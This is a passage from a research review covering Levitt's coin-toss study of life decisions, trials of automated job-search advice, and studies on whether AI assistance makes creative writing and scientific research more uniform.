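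Levitt, an economist and co-author of *Freakonomics*, set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change and tails meant leaving things as they were. Levitt recruited through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, Reddit and the press, and collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 on whether to quit a job and 1,686 on whether to break up with a partner. He surveyed participants two and six months later.

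After two months, 63% of respondents had done what the coin toss indicated, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. Only half of those who got heads had made the change, while three-quarters of those who got tails had stayed put. On important decisions, people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to change than people who got tails. On less important ones, such as going on a diet or dyeing their hair, the gap was 36 points.

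People who made a change were happier afterwards, but they may have differed from the others to begin with. The coin gets around this problem because chance alone decided who got heads. Six months after tossing a coin over an important decision, people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. Levitt attributes this gap to the people whose decision the coin changed:

effect of changing = gap in happiness / gap in share who changed = 0.24 / 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points

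This effect is very large, about one standard deviation, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.4. At two months the estimate was 0.55 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. For less important decisions, Levitt found no measurable effect on happiness at either time.

The volunteers tended to be young, male and highly educated. Many were fans of Levitt's work, and all were willing to consider letting a coin settle a problem in their lives. The study was also designed for people who couldn't make up their minds, so its result is weak evidence about people who are content with their job or marriage.

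Many participants also dropped out. Levitt received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months, although 3,655 participants never got that survey because the study ended first. An earlier version, Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2016), examines the problem using reports from friends and relatives whom some volunteers named as witnesses. People who had followed the coin, according to these witnesses, were about six percentage points more likely to answer the surveys, which might account for a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions. Happy people who got heads were not noticeably more likely to answer than happy people who got tails, so dropout probably didn't create the happiness result.

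A more serious weakness is the assumption that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because dividing by 0.112 multiplies any error by about nine. If getting heads made people report 0.1 points more happiness for some other reason, such as feeling encouraged or wanting to please Levitt, the estimate would rise by about 0.9 points.

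Even at face value, the study doesn't support deciding by chance. If changing made these people happier on average, a friend who advised them all to change would have done better than the coin, which favoured staying put about half the time. Levitt used chance to measure the effect of changing.

### Jobseekers and the problem of crowding

The strike and the coin pushed people towards a change without any information about whether it would suit them. Belot, Kircher and Muller tested a better-informed push. What Works Growth's *How to evaluate employment training* describes how 300 jobseekers in Edinburgh came to a computer lab once a week for 12 weeks to look for real jobs online. After three weeks, half of them got a version of the search tool that suggested other occupations.

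According to Microeconomic Insights' *Providing low-cost labor market information to assist jobseekers*, the suggestions came from data on the occupations people had moved between and from O\*NET, an online career tool that lists related occupations for each line of work. A receptionist searching only for reception work might, for example, see vacancies in customer service.

*Providing Advice to Job Seekers at Low Cost* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2016) found that giving job seekers suggestions led them to consider a wider range of jobs and get more interviews. The effects were strongest for those who otherwise searched narrowly and had been out of work for a few months. This makes sense because narrow searchers have more untested options left, and several months without a job is a sign that their current approach isn't working.

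More interviews don't necessarily lead to more jobs, so a later trial measured whether long-term unemployed people in the UK found stable work and reached an earnings threshold. *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, by Belot, Kircher and Muller, reports positive effects on both, which were statistically significant among people who had searched on the site at least once. The effects were larger for those who had been unemployed longer.

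But unlike a route to work or a restaurant tip, a job can go to only one person. Suppose an occupation has ten vacancies and ten equally good applicants. If one more equally good person applies, they have a 10 in 11 chance of being hired. If an adviser sends forty more, each has a 10 in 50 chance, and so do the original ten, who would all have been hired otherwise.

A much larger trial in Denmark found a similar pattern. The researchers gave unemployed people online information about vacancies and suggested other occupations, varying the share of jobseekers who received this advice by region. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* reports that where fewer than half received it, recipients' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5% to 9.5% over the following year. Where more than 75% received it, recipients did no better than the control group, according to IZA World of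 Labor's *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*. Evidence from job applications suggests that the advice changed which occupations people competed for.

The Danish result matters for any adviser with a large share of the market. A trial of 300 people in one city can make broad advice look better than it would be if everyone followed it. The Danish result also shows that when options are scarce, widening each person's search isn't enough, and the adviser has to consider where it is sending everyone else.

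### Careers with hot streaks

Researchers can't randomly assign artists to varied or narrow careers, so the evidence on whole careers is observational. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* examines when artists, film directors and scientists had hot streaks, which are runs of unusually high-impact works produced close together. In all three groups, people tended to work in varied styles or on varied topics before a hot streak, then became more focused once it began.

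Wang, one of the researchers, says in Northwestern Engineering's *What Was Really the Secret Behind Van Gogh's Success* (2021) that exploration followed by exploitation shows "consistent associations with the onset of hot streaks". That order matches the strategy recommended in bandit theory. It doesn't support constant variety, since people did their best work after they had narrowed their focus.

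This association could have other explanations, though. A director whose thriller is a hit will get offers to make more thrillers, so success may cause the focus. The pattern also doesn't show how many people tried many styles and never had a hot streak. And some of these people may have varied their work because they liked variety, rather than to explore.

### What people do in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can calculate the best strategy and compare people's choices with it. Larcom and colleagues cite a survey of such experiments by Anderson (2012) as evidence that people experiment too little. They also cite Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), whose participants tended to stop searching once they had found something good enough. Economists call this *satisficing*, and it can be sensible if searching further takes a lot of time or effort.

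Psychologists distinguish two ways people explore. In *directed exploration*, you choose an option because you know little about it, much as a UCB rule does. In *random exploration*, your choices become less consistent, so you sometimes pick the option that looks worse, regardless of how much you know about it. A common experiment has people choose between two slot machines after seeing three payouts from one and only one from the other. If they have several choices left instead of one, they tend to pick the less familiar machine more often, and their choices become more erratic. People therefore seem to use both methods and to explore more when they can still use what they learn.

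People can also vary their choices too much. In a classic guessing task, a light appears on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30% of the time, in random order. Someone who always guesses left is correct 70% of the time. Many people instead guess left about 70% of the time and right about 30%, even after long experience, so they are correct only about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. They may be looking for a pattern, which would be worth finding if there were one, but in this task the search only makes their guesses less accurate.

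Levitt's data may include a real-life case. People whose coin toss favored splurging seemed, if anything, less happy two months later, but the estimate is imprecise and the effect had disappeared by six months.

### A push is different from a random choice

People in these studies gained when something prompted them to try a good alternative they had neglected. None of the studies shows that the alternative should be random, because none compared a randomly chosen alternative with a carefully chosen one. The Edinburgh trial comes closest to what an assistant might do, and its suggestions used data on which moves were realistic.

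The studies also don't show a healthy general level of exploration that an assistant could aim for. The right amount differs from person to person. If two people make the same journey every morning, one who has taken the same train for three years without trying another would be a good candidate for a suggestion, but one who has already compared four routes probably wouldn't be.

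## Does AI assistance make creative work more alike?

In most experiments, people produce more similar creative work when they use AI than when they work alone. The difference is usually modest, and it depends partly on whether the AI supplies the ideas or only helps with the wording.

### An experiment with 293 short stories

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment that much of the later research builds on. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, and randomly divided them into three groups. One group wrote unaided, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Using the AI was optional, but 88% of those with access used it at least once.

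Another 600 people rated six stories each, before learning which writers had access to AI. A story's novelty score combined ratings of how novel, original and rare it seemed. Its usefulness score reflected how well it suited its audience, whether it could be developed into a book, and how likely a publisher was to take it. Access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 8.1% and usefulness by 9.0%, while access to one idea raised them by 5.4% and 3.7%. Most of the benefit went to writers who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

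Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by taking the cosine between each story's embedding and the average embedding of all the other stories in its group, then multiplying by 100. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that the unaided stories averaged 89.96. Access to one AI idea added 0.87 points, and access to five added 0.72. In the 2025 paper's own experiment, ideas from varied AI personas produced no significant rise in similarity.

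Both increases are less than one point out of 100, but very short stories for the same readers all score close to 90 anyway, and the scores of unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points. The increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so d is roughly 0.5, a medium effect. You probably couldn't see the effect in any single story, but an editor reading hundreds of submissions might.

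The writers seem to have stayed close to the AI's ideas. Their stories were about four points more similar to the AI idea they had received than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. If the AI's ideas also resemble one another, writers who rely on them will produce more similar stories, even without seeing each other's work.

Doshi, Hauser and other researchers later also found better individual work but less collective variety in caption contests and collaborative storytelling, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*.

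### What the pooled studies find

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) provides the broadest estimate, pooling 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people who used generative AI with people who worked without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, which means a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would be more similar to its group than a randomly chosen unaided work is to its own about 59% of the time. The result held up in alternative analyses and was not explained by publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results.

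*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) had earlier found an effect more than twice as large, g = −0.86. Hedges' g is d with a correction for small samples, and it is negative here because the paper measured the change in diversity rather than in similarity. An effect of this size would raise the 59% to about 73%.

The larger figure is based on much less evidence. It comes from six comparisons in four studies with 1,017 participants, and its confidence interval runs from −0.40 to −1.33. Removing one outlier reduces the estimate to −0.66. One of the four studies also seems out of place because it compared short stories by people with stories by 60 language models working alone, which is weak evidence about people who write with AI help.

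The studies also used different kinds of task. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect when people had to generate ideas within constraints. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of finding ways to improve public transport. The effect was weaker in open-ended tasks such as listing creative uses for a paperclip, and the researchers found no strong evidence of differences between those tasks, writing and visual art. Constrained tasks may show a stronger effect because a well-defined problem has only a few obvious solutions and the AI suggests those first. Holzner and colleagues' small pool included research proposals and business concepts, which are constrained tasks.

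Scoring methods may account for some of the remaining gap. A story's similarity to the average of its group varies less than its similarity to one other story picked at random. The same increase in similarity therefore produces a larger effect size (d) when researchers compare each story with the average.

The estimate of 0.33 is the better guide because it draws on many more studies. But most of these experiments compare a group in which everyone has AI with a group in which nobody does, while in real populations only some people use it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) models partial adoption and finds that variety declines as more people work with the same AI agent. A small average effect could therefore matter more as adoption spreads, especially if people settle on one or two assistants.

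### When AI ideas increase variety

One large experiment found that AI made people's ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked more than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe.

Every participant saw example ideas before answering. In the control condition, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so. Each new answer then became an example for later participants in the same condition, so separate chains of ideas developed, some with ChatGPT's ideas in them and some without.

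Ashkinaze and colleagues found that when people saw many AI examples, their ideas differed more from one another, and this variety grew faster as the chain went on. The individual ideas were no more creative. Seeing only a few AI examples made no clear difference to variety or creativity, and neither did the labels.

Different control groups probably explain much of the disagreement with Doshi and Hauser. Unaided writers in the story experiment started from a blank page and drew on their own memories, whereas the control group in this experiment saw other people's answers first. People who build on each other's answers may keep repeating the same few ideas, and ChatGPT's suggestions would then add new ones. AI could therefore increase variety among people who see each other's answers but reduce it among people who work alone. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

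The participants also saw AI ideas only in passing, as people do when scrolling through social media, and nobody asked an assistant for help. The result is more relevant to a world full of AI-generated content than to a person who asks a chatbot what to write. Holzner and colleagues used this experiment to compare the creativity of people and AI but left it out of their diversity estimate. Including it would probably have made that estimate smaller.

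### People who want to stand out

Participants in a paid online experiment have little reason to be original, because they can finish sooner by accepting the AI's first suggestion, usually for the same pay. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether people use AI differently when they are paid to be original.

In one study, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In another, 400 people wrote a sales pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group wrote alone, and half could chat freely with an assistant based on GPT-5 mini. Jo and Raghavan also randomly varied how participants could earn a bonus. Some imagined entering a competition with thousands of entries, and only the most original work earned a bonus. The others could all earn one by meeting a standard of technical quality.

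Among people with AI access, 91% in the story study and 83% in the pitch study asked the AI for at least one complete draft. Those drafts were very similar, and many of the story drafts opened with the narrator waking up. People rarely submitted a draft unchanged, and their edits and follow-up requests restored much of the lost variety. But on most measures, the finished AI-assisted work was still more uniform than the work of people writing alone. This was true even of the stories, which participants had spent up to five minutes planning before they could use the AI.

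Rewarding originality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied. The stories also became more varied, but the change was not statistically significant. In both studies, AI users still produced less varied work than people working alone. Those rewarded for originality kept using the AI but copied less of its text word for word. In the story study, they also spent up to 50% more time writing prompts without a matching gain in variety, so any gain seems to have come mostly from their own edits. Their writing scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

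The two bonus schemes had different goals, but only one was also a contest, so the experiment can't separate the desire to be original from the desire to beat other people. It does suggest that experiments without such rewards overstate how much AI narrows the work of people who have a good reason to stand out. Experience with AI doesn't seem to help in the same way, since participants who knew the tools well relied more on their suggestions and produced more similar work.

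In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after the arrival of ChatGPT. They found that the variety of words went up while the variety of ideas went down. Other things may have changed between those years, but their controlled experiments also point to AI as a cause. Jo and Raghavan mention admissions essays as a case where people might take the trouble to differ. Applicants do compete hard for places, but like the parents choosing baby names, they can't see what the AI suggests to everyone else.

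### Ideas and wording

If AI narrows variety mainly by supplying ideas, people could keep that variety by coming up with their own ideas before asking for help. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tested this with native and non-native English writers, who made up metaphors and explained them.

Some participants wrote without AI. Others received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation (*AI ideation*). A third group came up with their own metaphors and received AI help only with the explanation (*AI refinement*). The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others in its group, so higher numbers mean less variety.

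| | Native writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI ideation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI refinement | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Without AI, non-native writers produced more varied metaphors than native writers, perhaps because they could draw on the imagery of another language. Using AI to generate ideas made both groups' metaphors more uniform. Uniformity rose by 0.036 among native writers, more than the initial gap between the two groups. Using AI for refinement left the metaphors almost as varied as they were without AI.

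AI ideation also seems to have erased most of the non-native writers' advantage, though the evidence for this is weaker. With AI ideation, the gap between native and non-native writers was no longer statistically detectable, but a direct test of whether it had shrunk was inconclusive. Non-native writers who worked with the AI in their own language produced the most varied metaphors of all AI users. However, they chose that language themselves, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

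The good result for refinement is partly due to the experiment's design, because people wrote those metaphors before the AI contributed anything. When Dong and Yakura analysed the metaphors together with their explanations, the refinement group was more uniform than the group without AI, and no more varied than the ideation group. AI help therefore made whichever part of the work it was used for more uniform. Someone who cares more about a distinctive idea than a distinctive style can still ask for help with the style.

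Writers may not choose to work this way, though. Independent raters generally gave higher marks to writers who had used AI for ideas, so writers who want good ratings have a reason to use it even though it makes the group's work more alike. Non-native writers working in their own language were an exception, with both better ratings and more variety.

A much larger study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*), examined AI's effect on style using over 880,000 texts from seven datasets. In one part, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish them. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and compared how much the scores varied before and after polishing.

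Rewriting reduced the variance by 21% to 50%, depending on the texts and the model. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a text's typical distance from the average fell by about 11% to 29%. The researchers compared the same texts before and after, so the rewriting must have caused the change. But they accepted every rewrite in full, which Jo and Raghavan's participants often did not do. The models are also several generations old.

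Sourati and colleagues conclude that the rewrites kept the core content, since 87% of them had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to the original. This is weak evidence that the rewrites argue the same thing, because changing a few words can reverse a text's conclusion and may barely change its embedding.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that language models do change the meaning of essays they revise. The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, each with comments from an expert. The students had revised their own essays, and the researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three newer models. The students' revisions made small changes in meaning, in many different directions. The models' revisions made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar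 corrections.

For example, one student concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. After Claude Haiku corrected the grammar, the essay said that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The edit turned the student's doubt into a condition for going ahead. If thousands of students use the same model to correct their grammar, small changes like this could make the opinions in their essays more alike.

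Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common among people who used AI extensively. Participants chose how much to use it, and those without strong opinions may have been more willing to let the AI write.

### Has published writing changed since ChatGPT?

Laboratory effects might disappear in ordinary life, where people use AI for some texts and not others. So Sourati and colleagues also tracked nearly 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles on the site Patch and abstracts of computer science papers, month by month from 2018. They used a detection program to estimate how many were AI-written.

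Variation in writing complexity fell after the release of ChatGPT in all three. But the details make it hard to say how much of the fall AI caused:

- In the research abstracts, variation was already falling before ChatGPT. Afterwards it fell more than twice as fast.
- On Reddit, it declined gradually after the release. Earlier changes in AI use helped to predict the decline, but the calculation looked back over 20 months, and the data end only two years after ChatGPT appeared.
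- In the local news, most of the drop came at the moment of release, before many reporters could have changed how they worked. Changes in AI use did not significantly predict it.

The fall in the abstracts is the most convincing, because computer scientists adopted these tools early and the link with AI use appeared after a shorter delay of five months. Even for the abstracts, the statistical test shows only that one trend helps predict another, not that it causes the other.

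Other time trends have turned out not to be real. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that some embedding models give higher similarity scores to long texts than to short ones, regardless of topic. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths, and average similarity in one widely used model rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 words.

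By the same measure, technical answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, seemed to have become more alike since ChatGPT's release. But Liu and Shu found the same apparent trend when they replaced every answer with a random one of equal length. This problem doesn't undermine Doshi and Hauser's result, which Liu and Shu treat as genuine, and it doesn't apply directly to Sourati and colleagues, who measured complexity instead of embedding similarity. Still, people's habits change for many reasons, so a trend that begins around late 2022 isn't necessarily due to ChatGPT.

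De Rooij and Biskjaer found a small reduction in variety across the real-world studies in their review, including studies of published essays and visual art. Dolan notes that few such studies exist, so the evidence that AI can make creative work more alike is much stronger than the evidence on how much it has done so.

### Does the sameness last?

If AI only affects the work people do with it, they can recover their variety by working without it, but if it changes how they think, the effect could extend to work they do without AI.

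*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found something much more limited than viral posts about it claimed. According to birolbaskan, in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, those posts said that anyone who had used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming in the past six months might have suffered permanent damage. The study followed 61 students, who listed unusual uses for objects and proposed new product features every day for a week. Everyone worked unaided on the first and last days, and 31 of them used ChatGPT on the five days in between. A month later, both groups listed uses for a sponge, again without AI.

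The students with ChatGPT had more novel and useful ideas while they were using it. Once it was gone, their creativity returned to roughly the level of the other group, and it did not fall below that level. Their ideas did remain somewhat more alike, as these average similarities for the unusual-uses task show:

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (nobody uses AI) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
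| Days 2–6 | 0.30–0.48 | 0.45–0.59 |
| Day 7 (nobody uses AI) | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 (nobody uses AI) | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The gap on day 30 was a little under half the average gap while the students were using ChatGPT. There are three reasons to doubt this result. A lingering influence should weaken with time, but the gap was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7. Another measure in the same paper, based on how widely the answers varied in meaning, showed no difference between the groups on day 7. And 31 students form 465 pairs, which a simple statistical test would wrongly treat as independent.

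Text length may also be a problem. On day 30, the former ChatGPT users came up with more kinds of use for the sponge (5.4 on average, compared with 4.3), so their answers may have been longer. Longer answers can look more similar in some embedding models and are more likely to share phrases.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence, from two experiments with 1,100 participants in total. In one, people thought of creative uses for three objects in turn. Some worked alone, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and some saw seven strategies for finding their own ideas. After playing the computer game Snake for a minute, everyone repeated the task with a new object and no help.

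Neither lists of answers nor strategies for finding them made people more original or productive on the final task, and in some cases their ideas were less original and less varied. Kumar and colleagues attribute the lasting similarity to the strategies, although a strategy might seem to leave more room for individuality than a list of answers. A strategy for finding uses for a tyre also works for a bottle, which a specific idea for the tyre does not, so people who learned the same strategy may go on to find similar ideas.

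The final task came only minutes after the help, so the experiment can't show how long the similarity lasts. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of persistence when they pooled the few studies that tested for it, but they call the evidence preliminary. The effect may not be specific to AI, either. Students whose teacher gave them all the same seven strategies might also come up with more similar ideas, and Kumar and colleagues had no such group for comparison.

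## Does AI narrow what scientists study?

A loss of variety could do more harm in science than in fiction, because scientists build on each other's published results. If every laboratory studies the same proteins, nobody learns what the neglected ones do. The evidence that AI reduces variety in research is mixed. Papers that use AI as a research instrument cluster on fewer topics, but this seems to be partly because those topics have the most data. Grant proposals written with language models are slightly less distinctive than others, which looks more like what would happen if many scientists took advice from the same source.

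### A study of 41.3 million papers

The best-known evidence is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study scientists who use AI rather than develop it.

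To find the papers that used AI, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on titles and abstracts from eight AI journals and conferences, with a random sample of other papers for contrast. They used the trained model to find more AI publications, then trained it again on those. Twelve experts checked 1,320 papers, with three experts to each paper. Measured against the experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, which combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the model found. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

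"AI" here covers far more than chatbots. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. A geologist who used either could count as an AI adopter, but one who asked ChatGPT what to study next would count only if the paper's title or abstract mentioned it.

Scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who adopted it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and the papers that cited them cited one another 22% less.

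### How the study measured spread and engagement

Hao and colleagues used an embedding model to give each paper a position in a space of 768 dimensions. For each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers at random, calculated their average position c, and measured how far the most distant paper was from it:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i. They did the same with 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, repeated the procedure 1,000 times and compared the medians. The AI papers had a smaller extent in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

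The 4.63% is therefore a difference in distance, not in the number of topics. It depends on the most unusual paper in each sample, although a second measure, which reflects how evenly the papers are distributed, differs in the same direction. AI papers may also be closer together partly because they share terms such as "neural network", whatever their subject.

The figure also doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%. Only seven or eight of every thousand papers in the full collection used AI. AI narrows a field only if scientists give up other topics to write AI papers, and comparing AI papers with other papers can't show whether that has happened.

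Hao and colleagues measured engagement by taking all the papers that cite the same original paper and counting how many cite each other. Ten such papers form 45 pairs. If citations linked nine of those pairs when the original was a conventional paper, they would link about seven when it was an AI paper.

The researchers describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on each other's work. They also found that the papers citing an AI paper are spread 3.46% more widely than those citing a conventional one, which suggests a more innocent explanation. For example, a botanist and a radiologist may cite the same image-recognition method but have no reason to cite each other.

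### Did AI cause these differences?

Successful scientists may be more likely to adopt AI. In the career analysis, anyone with at least one AI paper counts as an adopter. If each paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 50 papers would have a 31% chance of counting as an adopter, and one with five papers a 4% chance. Adopters would look more productive even if AI had no effect on their output.

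Hao and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, matching 11,019 scientists who adopted AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar citation counts up to then but never adopted it. By their tenth year, the adopters received 24% more citations a year. In a similar comparison of productivity, adopters published 10% more papers. These gains are far smaller than the raw gaps of 384% for citations and 202% for papers, and the matched scientists may still have differed in ambition or resources.

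Hao and colleagues date the start of the generative AI era to 2023, so most of their evidence predates chatbots. They repeated the main analyses on the 4.8 million papers published since then and found consistent results. But even in these papers, their method detects only AI mentioned in the title or abstract, so it would miss most private conversations with an assistant.

The researchers explain the narrowing by arguing that AI works best where data are plentiful. Across 1,883 topics, AI use had almost no relationship with how strongly funding agencies favoured AI research on a topic or how influential its earlier papers were. AI use rose with the availability of data, and the correlation grew from 0.24 in the early machine-learning era to 0.43 in the latest one. The measure of availability is crude, since it counts words such as "data" and "dataset" in titles and abstracts. AI papers also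 remained more concentrated than others when the researchers compared topics with similar amounts of data, so data availability can't be the whole explanation.

Scientists would move towards the same data-rich questions if their tools worked better there, even if they never used the same chatbot. This problem therefore differs from the one created by a shared adviser. Varying a chatbot's suggestions would do little about it, but collecting data on neglected questions might do a lot. Hao and colleagues accordingly call for AI that helps scientists observe and experiment, as well as analyse existing data.

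AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, broadened basic protein research by supplying missing information. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. They have found no similar shift so far in early-stage drug development.

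### More novel papers on fewer topics

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that didn't, all from 2004 to 2024, and found that those that used AI were more novel. This seems at first to contradict Hao and colleagues.

They measured novelty in two ways. One was whether the combination of journals and conferences a paper cites is among the most unusual 10% in its field. The other was whether its title or abstract introduces a new phrase that at least one later paper reuses. After adjusting for differences such as field, year and number of authors, AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to combine unusual sources and 5.0 points more likely to introduce a phrase that was later reused.

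The size of the advantage depended on how the scientists used AI. The table shows the difference from papers without AI, in percentage points:

| Use of AI | Unusual combination of sources | New phrase that others reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Applying an existing model | +19.1 | +2.3 |
| Adapting a model to a scientific problem | +12.0 | +10.2 |
| Developing new AI methods | +10.3 | +7.3 |

The large number at the top left is less impressive than it looks, because a paper that uses image recognition to study cells, for example, has to cite both computer science and biology, which almost automatically counts as an unusual combination. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain much of the effect. The result for new phrases depends on the adjustments. Without them, AI papers were slightly less likely than other papers to introduce a new phrase (20.6% compared with 22.4%).

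Both studies can be right, because novelty compares one paper with earlier work, while spread compares many papers with each other. If a hundred laboratories used the same new image-recognition model to count cells under a microscope, each paper would score as novel because it combined sources that researchers rarely cite together, but the hundred papers would closely resemble one another. Similarly, the name Elara is rare among people but common in AI-written stories.

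Other evidence also suggests that research using AI is concentrated on a few topics. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) calculated how much of each field's research falls within its five most common topics. In most fields, that share was 20 percentage points higher for work that used AI. Work that used other methods was no more concentrated than work that reported no methods, so the pattern doesn't apply to research methods in general.

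Ding and colleagues found that adapting AI to a problem is associated with more new concepts than applying it off the shelf, which may be their most useful finding. But scientists with the skill and money to adapt a model may have been more original anyway, so the difference isn't necessarily due to the AI.

### Grant proposals written with language models

Proposals are better for detecting the influence of a shared AI adviser, because scientists write them before they commit to a project. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses confidential proposals from two large American universities to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), along with the public abstracts of grants that the two agencies awarded. According to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026),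 the data include 5,700 proposals and 131,000 awards from 2021 to 2025.

To estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written or revised, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021 and compared the words it favoured with those in the originals. They then ranked the new abstracts by their average distance from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year.

Awards at the 75th percentile of language model use ranked lower in distinctiveness than those at the 25th, by about 5 percentile points at the NSF and 4 at the NIH. A typical proposal would fall from the middle of the ranking to about the 45th percentile. This small shift doesn't support the claim in Times Higher Education that the ideas "often replicate prior projects".

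The comparison is stronger than most because it is between proposals by the same scientist, so the difference can't be explained just by less original scientists using more AI. But Qian and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference, because a scientist who is short of time might both choose a safer project and ask a chatbot to write it up.

They also checked whether the models had changed only the style. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the 2021 abstracts, their average distinctiveness barely changed. This suggests that the less distinctive proposals contained more conventional ideas, not just more conventional wording. But the test only had one old model rewrite finished abstracts, and a scientist who asks a newer model to develop a rough idea might get a different result.

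Scientists may have a reason to accept a narrower range of research. At the NIH, heavy use of language models in grant proposals was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more publications from funded projects, but no clear increase in highly cited papers. The NSF data showed neither advantage. If NIH reviewers do prefer these proposals, each applicant gains by using AI even if the agency ends up with a narrower choice of projects.

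### Are published papers becoming more alike?

In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) found a sharp increase in passages that resemble recent work. They compared about 26,000 papers from eight fields with a sample of papers from the preceding five years. The sample was always the same size, so the growth of the literature didn't create more chances to find a match. They also compared passages of fixed length, because long texts can look more similar than short ones.

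From 2015 to 2020, an average of 0.43% of a paper's text resembled a passage in the sample. By 2025 the figure was 1.34%, and a quarter of papers contained at least one such passage. A language model judged that 139 of the matching pairs from 2025 expressed the same scientific idea, compared with about 26 per year before 2021. Chatbots are a plausible contributor to the rise, but it appears to have started in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

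A larger study found little change in the variety of topics. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much random pairs of papers from each year differed in words and scientific terms. Variety stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, but the fall began long before 2022 and seems to have slowed since 2021.

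Variety also seemed to fall in the health and life sciences, and faster after 2022, but mostly because papers had become more alike in format. Most of the decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, such as those used in licensing and contributor statements. Without that check, the decline would have looked like a clear effect of ChatGPT.

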